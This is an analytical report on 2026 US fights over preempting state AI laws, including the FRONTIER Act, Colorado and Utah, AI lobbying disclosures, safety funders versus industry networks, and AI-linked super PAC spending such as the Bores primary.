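| Defence bill, late 2025 | Ban enforcement of state AI laws | Needed the votes of some Senate Democrats | Failed |
| Litigation task force, under Order 14365 | Sue states over their AI laws | A court has to find that the state law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with federal law | Colorado replaced its law before any ruling |
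| Broadband penalty, under Order 14365 | Withhold some funds from states with "onerous" AI laws | Agencies can add only conditions that Congress has allowed | Open to challenge by states |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No force unless Congress legislates | Congress has not enacted it |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement, July 2026 | Argue that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Does not bind courts | A proposal |

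The Justice Department's litigation task force, whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws, has a difficult job. One of the order's theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the farmers who would bear its costs were in other states. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike should be hard to defeat on that ground. The task force would have a better chance against a state law that clearly contradicts a federal one, but there are few federal AI laws.

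The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Implied preemption means a court finds that the state and federal laws can't operate together, even though Congress never wrote an override into the statute. Trump's order had suggested that such a conflict could arise when a state makes a developer alter truthful outputs, since the altered outputs might deceive consumers. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would hardly affect a law like SB 53, because developers can publish a safety plan without deceiving customers.

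EPIC, the privacy group that had criticised Colorado's new law, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law, but Congress can give an agency the power to do so through binding rules.

### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people.

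Colorado had begun to retreat from its original law long before Trump's order, though the White House might claim the law's replacement as a victory. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators postponed its start in 2025. The suits may have hurried the replacement or made it weaker, but the dates don't show that they caused it.

The clearest federal success came in Utah and required only a letter. Republican representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child-protection plans for widely used chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it went no further after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter of 12 February. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the Senate, while Keith reports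 that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back. Both could be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that are about to fail.

This did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters in a primary weigh many issues, though, so the result is weak evidence of how they felt about frontier AI.

In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". The trade group had some reason to hope for a veto, because Lamont had helped to stop AI bills in 2024 and 2025 by threatening to veto them, but he signed SB 5. As a Democrat, he had much less to fear from the White House than Utah's Republican senators did. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according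 to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Opponents of state rules kept changing venue, as the theory predicts, and sometimes prepared the next one before losing in the last. But the dramatic reversal didn't follow, because Congress had the power to override state laws but lacked the votes, and Trump couldn't override them alone. The threat of federal action may still have discouraged state legislators from introducing some bills, an effect that counting state laws would miss.

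### From a broad draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered safety advocates federal duties for frontier developers in return for the loss of state ones. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

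Opposition again crossed party lines. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics, and two technology trade associations among the supporters. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators warned that companies would use the clause in court to get state rules struck down. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption made it do more harm than good as written.

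The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and narrowed the preemption clause. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The sponsors probably narrowed the clause more in response to the criticism than to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that attack only two days before the bill appeared, which left little time to rewrite it.

Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), federal duties start with developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill adds two higher tiers, measured over three years:

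- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also have a licensed outside organisation assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These duties go well beyond SB 53.

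In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. All three were already law, so "new" presumably means additional to the federal duties rather than passed after them, but a court might read it differently.

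Four savings clauses would let states still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate those who use or deploy AI, protect minors, and control their own governments' AI. Utah's bill would lose its safety plan and incident reports but keep its child-protection plan. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, since it falls outside all three preempted areas.

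Reactions were warmer than in June. Nat Purser, who had been worried about the earlier draft, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the new clause is in some ways broader than that praise suggests. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. The ban on state incident reporting also covers incidents with any AI model, so a state could not specifically require a smaller AI developer to report the theft of its model, even though the federal bill would not require it either.

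On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed replacing this clause with floor preemption, which would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had published only an outline, without the wording that matters most.

### One audit rule under each version

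Suppose a state requires quarterly outside audits of how developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier train and test models, and the state picks the auditor. The federal bill requires an outside assessment at least every six months, by an organisation the developer chooses.

| Version | Could the state enforce its rule? |
| --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No, for ten years |
| Cruz's funding condition, June 2025 | Yes, if it gave up the new federal money |
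| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Yes, unless a court stopped it, but it might lose some broadband funds |
| House draft, June 2026 | Probably not, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | No, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Yes, if the rule counts as more protective |

Under the November outline, this rule should easily qualify as "more protective" if its audits are as thorough as the federal assessments, because there would be four a year instead of two. The answer is less clear if the state's auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, while the federal assessors also judge whether the plan is good enough. The state's audits would then be more frequent but less demanding. If the bill doesn't specify whether such a rule still qualifies, courts will decide, perhaps differently in different parts of the country.

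A floor also would not resolve much of the industry's complaint. If ten states passed the quarterly rule and each appointed its own auditor, one developer could face 40 state audits a year on top of at least two federal assessments. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits, much as SB 53 lets California accept equivalent federal incident reports, but a floor would not require them to.

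### One rulebook or fifty

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, set out the industry's case at a conference in Washington on 1 December. Keith reports that Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Schruers added that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost of complying could drive smaller businesses out of some states.

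Conflicting duties are a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve the conflict he described, because its savings clause for minors expressly keeps state rules on age verification. The argument about small businesses is also weak against frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on very large companies. It is much stronger against laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which also covered businesses that merely used AI to make decisions about people.

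CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster, so the result depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If preemption sped up adoption by half as much as Wagener assumed, the extra revenue would fall by roughly half. He also made the estimate for preemption in general, eight months before the FRONTIER Act existed. A law that overrides only three kinds of duty on AI developers should save much less.

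The states mainly reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia, who was on the same panel, called states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. He also said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", an objection to the June draft that applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act as introduced would do. That is in some tension with his own bill, which regulates frontier developers. The best defence of the bill is that Utah need not wait for a federal law that may never come.

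EPIC's Alan Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts would settle direct contradictions between state and federal law, as they already do. States would have less reason to go further, which might give companies most of the uniformity they want. But Congress would first have to accept a standard that many of those companies have opposed.

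### The closing session of Congress

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identified chip export controls as the AI measure that Congress might pass before the session ended. Lau and colleagues describe negotiations to add such controls to the defence bill, which Scalise had wanted to use for preemption a year earlier.

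Ted Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to use the session for his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he accepts preemption in principle but would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. On 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident there would be one. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

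## Financial records: lobbying disclosures and donor networks

CCIA and the companies it represents have to report what they spend on federal lobbying, so lobbying is one of the few kinds of influence with public spending figures. Reporters quote the totals every quarter, but they are less informative about AI policy than they appear.

### What the filings record

An organisation with its own lobbyists must register with Congress if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It then files quarterly reports giving its total spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, its lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to report what it spent on each subject, which side it took or which officials it spoke to.

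Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is a paid representative who contacts senior officials more than once and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. In one of the guidance's examples, a law firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays, because one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 per cent but contacts no one.

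Lobbying disclosures can leave out a lot, as the phone calls before Trump cancelled his signing ceremony in May 2026 show. David Sacks had left his White House post, and a private citizen who phones the president on his own behalf doesn't have to file a disclosure. If Mark Zuckerberg called on Meta's behalf, Meta should include the cost in its reported lobbying spending, but it doesn't have to list him as a lobbyist unless he spends at least a fifth of his time lobbying. Grants to think tanks also stay out of the filings unless they pay for lobbying. A company that only pays dues to a trade association doesn't have to be named in the association's report.

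The EU's transparency register has similar gaps. Companies estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a band and list the laws that interest them, but do not divide the money between those laws or state a position. Senior Commission officials publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists but not chance conversations. The register is more informative about think tanks, because non-commercial organisations that register must name their large contributors.

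Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, cites a Financial Times analysis that puts EU lobbying spending at nearly €10 million each for Amazon and Meta, €7 million for Microsoft and €4.5 million for Google. Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than any single European company. But meeting counts don't capture the help Mistral got during the AI Act talks, when the French government argued for much of what the company wanted.

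### The 2026 totals

The latest American figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying | Period | Caution |
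| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Covers many subjects besides AI |
| Google | $3.57 million | April–June 2026 | Covers many subjects besides AI |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | April–June 2026 | Covers many subjects besides AI |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September 2026 | Uses the tax code's definition of lobbying |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September 2026 | Uses the lobbying law's definition |
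| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September 2026 | Uses the lobbying law's definition |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1 million | All of 2025 | Payments to outside firms only |

Nvidia's total isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. The tax code's definition includes lobbying of state governments and campaigns that ask the public to contact officials, but it covers fewer executive branch officials.

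Published totals for lobbying spending can differ from the sum of the companies' own filings. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Double counting is a more likely explanation than the one Infobae gives, which is that accounting methods differ. A company's total already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. Different accounting methods would change the amount each company files, but not how those amounts add up.

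The same mistake may explain a discrepancy in OpenAI's figures. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for the first half of 2025. A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its half-year spending to $2.22 million, which implies a 2025 figure of just over $1.1 million.

A company's total lobbying spending doesn't show how much it spent on AI. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reports that Amazon spent $4.5 million in the second quarter of 2025 lobbying on Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what users post), satellite communications, AI, music licensing, taxes, fraud, trade and telehealth. An equal split would put about $560,000 towards AI, but the actual amount could be almost nothing or most of the total.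 "AI" in a lobbying filing could also refer to copyright or government contracts rather than safety rules for frontier models.

Trends are more informative for companies that do little besides AI. Anthropic reported spending at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and about 40 times as much three years later. *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, from the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, puts OpenAI's spending at $380,000 for all of 2023. Meta's quarterly spending rose only from $5.1 million to $5.9 million over the same three years, while AI became much more important to its business. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. These companies could have moved existing lobbyists onto AI, which their totals wouldn't show.

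The filings also reveal little about what a company wants. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, has fought the controls. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Developers might need that protection to coordinate a slowdown, but they could also use it to weaken competition. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the case when he tells POGO that "all of the money" is against regulation. POGO notes that some of the companies want more oversight.

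### How many organisations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles lobbying filings, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The Financial Times, as reported by PYMNTS, counted more than 500 in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the first half of 2024 and almost double the number in 2023.

Many of the organizations that lobby on AI have little interest in frontier models. In 2023 they included Coca-Cola, Nike, the main American sports leagues and AARP, which represents older people and was worried about age discrimination in AI hiring. Some oppose the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wanted stronger copyright protection.

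Bloomberg Government calculates that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This overstates what clients paid those firms to lobby on AI, because it includes the full fee whenever a report mentions AI among other subjects, and its search terms include "augmented reality" and "autonomous car". The figure also leaves out companies' own lobbyists, so it understates AI lobbying as a whole, and it misses advice that nobody has to report. For example, the firm Forbes Tate helps the defence company TurbineOne with its AI messaging but isn't registered to lobby for it.

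### The safety funders

Most of the money behind the AI safety agenda doesn't appear in lobbying filings. American tax law largely bars private foundations from lobbying and limits how much lobbying charities can do, so funders mainly support research, fellowships and advocacy groups. Comparing the two sides' filings therefore makes the safety side look less well funded than it is.

The AI safety movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which became a major source of AI analysis for Washington. It has also given grants to RAND and funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technical specialists and pays many of them to work for a year or two in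 congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has a separate source of money. In 2021, well before ChatGPT, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that had briefly become very valuable. Politico reported in 2024 that the gift was worth about $665 million. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mistakenly gives the year of Politico's report as the year of the gift.

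The Center for AI Policy complains that safety groups have "nowhere near" the money that technology companies put into lobbying. Critics can point to the Buterin gift, which was more than 100 times what Meta spends on lobbying in a quarter. Neither comparison is very good, because the institute can spread a single gift over decades and use it for many things besides policy, and the companies also pay for trade associations, advertising, research and AI super PACs.

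### The industry's network

Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023 and reported spending $120,000 in the quarter it registered. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces a network, with Andreessen Horowitz now at its centre, through former employees of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, helps to run the super PAC Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, a former vice president there, runs an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. Josh Arnold, another former executive, lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

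The connections are documented, but they don't prove that anyone coordinated a particular campaign. Transformer isn't neutral either, because its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Open Philanthropy.

Trade associations let companies argue for a position without putting their own names to it. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice, which attacked Biden's order, and technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, which called the dangers behind SB 1047 fictional. Some companies also share lobbying firms. Issue One is a group that campaigns against money in politics. Its *Reeling from major lawsuit losses, Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026) counts 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first three months of 2026. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

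Companies also pay for policy research. The Center for Data Innovation, which argued against restricting open weights, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies. Like the safety funders' grants, this money affects which arguments officials hear most often, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

### Did safety funders capture policy?

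In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI staff in important congressional offices and agencies. In December it published its article on RAND and Biden's executive order. Critics in industry later extended the charge to Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

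Put together, the accusation makes four claims:

- A few donors with similar beliefs paid for much of the AI expertise in Washington.
- The people they paid for helped to make policy.
- Policy would have been different without them.
- The difference benefited the donors, or companies close to them, at the public's expense.

The funding is well documented, but it is less clear whether it paid for "much of" Washington's expertise, since companies and universities also supplied a lot. Officials in 2023 were short of people who understood the technology. In that situation, a donor gets more influence per dollar by paying salaries than by paying for another report.

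The people funded also took part in policymaking. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with Biden's executive order on AI and said that sharing expertise with policymakers is its job. Horizon replied that its fellows work for the offices that host them and don't have to hold any particular view of AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. These are good answers to the charge that donors were giving orders, but they don't address how donors choose whom to fund. A funder doesn't need to give orders to an organisation it picked because they already share the same concerns.

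It is much harder to show that the donors changed policy. The clauses in Biden's executive order on reporting on large models and screening synthetic DNA closely matched Open Philanthropy's concerns, and the specialists probably shaped them. But Biden was already worried about AI, the companies had promised similar safety tests in July 2023, and much of the order dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy. Congress hosted many of the fellows but passed no frontier AI law, so any attempt to capture it failed.

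The claim about who benefited rests on the funders' ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, though he has reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Until late 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. These are real conflicts of interest, and officials should have known about them. But the reporting duty would have applied to Anthropic too, and not to small start-ups. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in reply to Sacks about SB 53.

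Thorstad argues that a leading argument for existential risk, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, is too weak to support the attention governments have given it. His criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If he is right, sincere donors may have spent a great deal promoting a mistake. That would be a serious problem, but it would be different from capture, and disclosing the grants wouldn't fix it.

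### The same tests for industry

Industry has paid for congressional staff too. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

| Test | Safety funders | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do they disclose the money? | Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants; a fellow's link to a donor may still be hard to see | Companies report lobbying totals; non-profits such as Build American AI generally needn't name their donors |
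| Do they control the content? | Open Philanthropy denied directing Horizon's fellows; most grant agreements are private | AAAS also said it kept donors away from its fellows; lobbyists openly argue for their clients |
| Do they have a financial stake? | Usually none, but some funders had ties to Anthropic | Direct: rules change costs, sales and the value of investments |
| Do their people enter government? | Ben Buchanan went from the Georgetown centre to the Biden White House | Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to the Trump White House |

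The clearest difference is financial stake. A venture firm stands to lose money if a rule makes its companies less valuable, whereas Coefficient Giving loses none if Congress rejects a safety bill. But a donor with no financial stake can still be biased, and one who believes that humanity's survival is at risk may be more determined than an investor worried about returns.

Sacks is a harder case than Krishnan because he kept an interest in his venture firm under White House ethics waivers while he advised Trump. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows over conflicts of interest should object at least as strongly to that arrangement. Safety advocates who object to Sacks should also accept questions about Karnofsky and Matheny.

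### Does lobbying money change outcomes?

The best-known study of lobbying's effect on policy is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They drew a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for up to four years between 1999 and 2002. In most cases policy didn't change. When it did, the change was often large. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time.

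Part of the explanation is that rich and poor organisations often work on the same side, as when a large company and a consumer group both oppose a bill. Existing law also reflects earlier contests that wealthy groups may have won, so they often only need to prevent change. And the sample couldn't include problems that money had kept off the agenda. The finding therefore shows only that a larger budget is a poor predictor of who will win a dispute already under way, not that money is useless.

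Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage in the study, which fits what has happened to AI policy in Congress. Proposals for licensing failed, and so did the industry's attempts to override state laws. The industry's failure makes it harder to attribute the lack of federal regulation of frontier models to lobbying.

Later research explains why companies might spend heavily on lobbying even if the money rarely decides the result. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but Kang estimated an average return of more than 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much. In an invented AI example, if a rule would cost a developer $500 million, spending $2 million to lower its chance of passing by one percentage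 point would bring an expected saving of $5 million, even though the rule would remain almost as likely to pass.

Clients also seem to pay lobbyists for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent, though they presumably knew as much about policy as before. The timing makes this fairly convincing evidence that clients pay for access, but the study didn't test whether the access changed any laws.

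No published study appears to have isolated an effect of lobbying money on an AI bill. People close to the fight have mixed opinions about it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told the Financial Times that the soft federal approach resulted from the "lobbying offensive", according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the fuller account in ot.gr. She also said industry had lost badly on state laws.

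Policy also drove part of the recent increase in lobbying spending. Axios reports that Anthropic's dealings with the administration reached a turning point with the export controls of June 2026. Anthropic's record spending came in the months after the controls, so it can't have caused them. A researcher who simply matched spending to decisions might conclude that lobbying causes regulation.

Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 is the clearest known case of a company changing a frontier AI bill, and it must have cost very little to write. That cost doesn't appear in the company's federal lobbying total, because federal law doesn't count contact with state legislatures as lobbying.

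## Elections and polls: the AI spending contest of 2026

Campaign filings, unlike lobbying reports, show which side a group took, because a super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission which candidate each advertisement supported or opposed. The 2026 elections were the first in which AI money on this scale went into congressional races, and it came from both sides of the regulation debate.

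### The model from cryptocurrency

The AI industry's side copied Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies. *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*, by Americans for Financial Reform, a group that wants stricter financial rules, reports that Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024. Separate affiliates handled Democrats and Republicans. They spent heavily in primaries, usually those of the party likely to win the seat, and often on candidates who already had a good chance of winning.

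Fairshake's advertisements seldom dealt with cryptocurrency. White, who writes a newsletter on the industry, says Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, mostly on attack ads that didn't mention cryptocurrency. The spending was meant as a message about cryptocurrency to other politicians. A New Yorker source quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror* said Fairshake would help its friends and "tear you apart" if you opposed it.

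If a group's expensive defeat of one candidate persuades fifty legislators to leave a subject alone, the group never has to spend against them, so the totals in its filings understate its influence. But a group can also get a reputation for power it hasn't earned. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* points out that Fairshake spent money in four of the six House races where the super PAC of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, spent most. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York, starting a month before Fairshake added its $2.08 million. Politicians who saw Bowman lose may have given the cryptocurrency industry too much of the credit.

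### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and shares a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, with Fairshake (Weigel, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025). Its affiliate Think Big backs Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, backs Republicans. Besides Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, its donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, according to the newsletter HR NEWS's summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The network's non-profit, Build American AI, had about $50 million in August 2026 and planned a campaign in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026).

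Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First has one super PAC for each party and a third for both. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, $20 million early in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the total raised at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

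The Intercept found that Anthropic had barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction has limited effect because that money can pay for staff and research, which frees other donors' money for campaigning. Like Build American AI, the non-profit doesn't have to disclose those donors, even though it wants more transparency from AI developers.

Meta concentrated on the states. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Meta's American Technology Excellence Project as a bipartisan super PAC meant partly to counter state regulation. Totals for congressional races exclude what such committees spend on candidates for state office.

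According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, the newest of these groups, in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, with backing from union members and AI safety researchers. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Fairshake's network had supported in 2024, and he lost (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch).

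Both large networks copied Fairshake's choice of advertising subjects. ArcaMax quotes an AI-funded advertisement that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma". American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment but not AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it. Gober won his primary, but because the advertisement didn't mention AI, his victory is very little evidence of what voters want from AI policy.

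### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan and was far behind the leaders when the group announced its campaign in November 2025. KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* reports that an early advertisement argued laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules that would crush innovation. Bores used the attack to present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared.

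Every count puts the spending against him at about $8 million, but counts of the spending on his side vary more. Totals based on federal filings give $13.2 million for the Public First network, NDTV Profit gives $15 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favour AI safety. These counts probably differ mostly because they include different committees.

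Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 per cent of votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1 per cent, Bores 35 and Jack Schlossberg 11. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but it's hard to say that the group caused his defeat, because Lasher was the favourite. Governor Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, all endorsed Lasher, and Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Together with the industry's $8 million, that made about $18 million of outside money against Bores, roughly as much as his own side spent.

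The opposite claim, that the attack helped Bores, has the same problem. KIOS carried an NPR report that the attack ads seemed mainly to have raised his profile. His profile did rise, but at least $13 million of supportive advertising would have raised it anyway. Much of that money might not have been spent without the attack, so even a perfect record of the spending couldn't separate the effect of the attack ads from that of the supportive ones.

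The industry gained little on policy. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and he promised much the same regulation as Bores had.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. As a signal, it succeeded if legislators became less willing to sponsor AI bills. Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, which counts against a strong deterrent effect, although its preemption clause would also give Leading the Future the national rulebook it wanted. Nobody appears to have measured whether the spending kept state legislators from introducing bills.

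### How much the networks spent

After the election, Leading the Future's total was at least $54 million and Public First's, by its own count, was more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. Together they come to $117 million, but The Intercept analyzed federal filings and found only about half as much direct spending on candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
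| Primaries, direct spending | $27.4 million | $23.3 million | $50.7 million |
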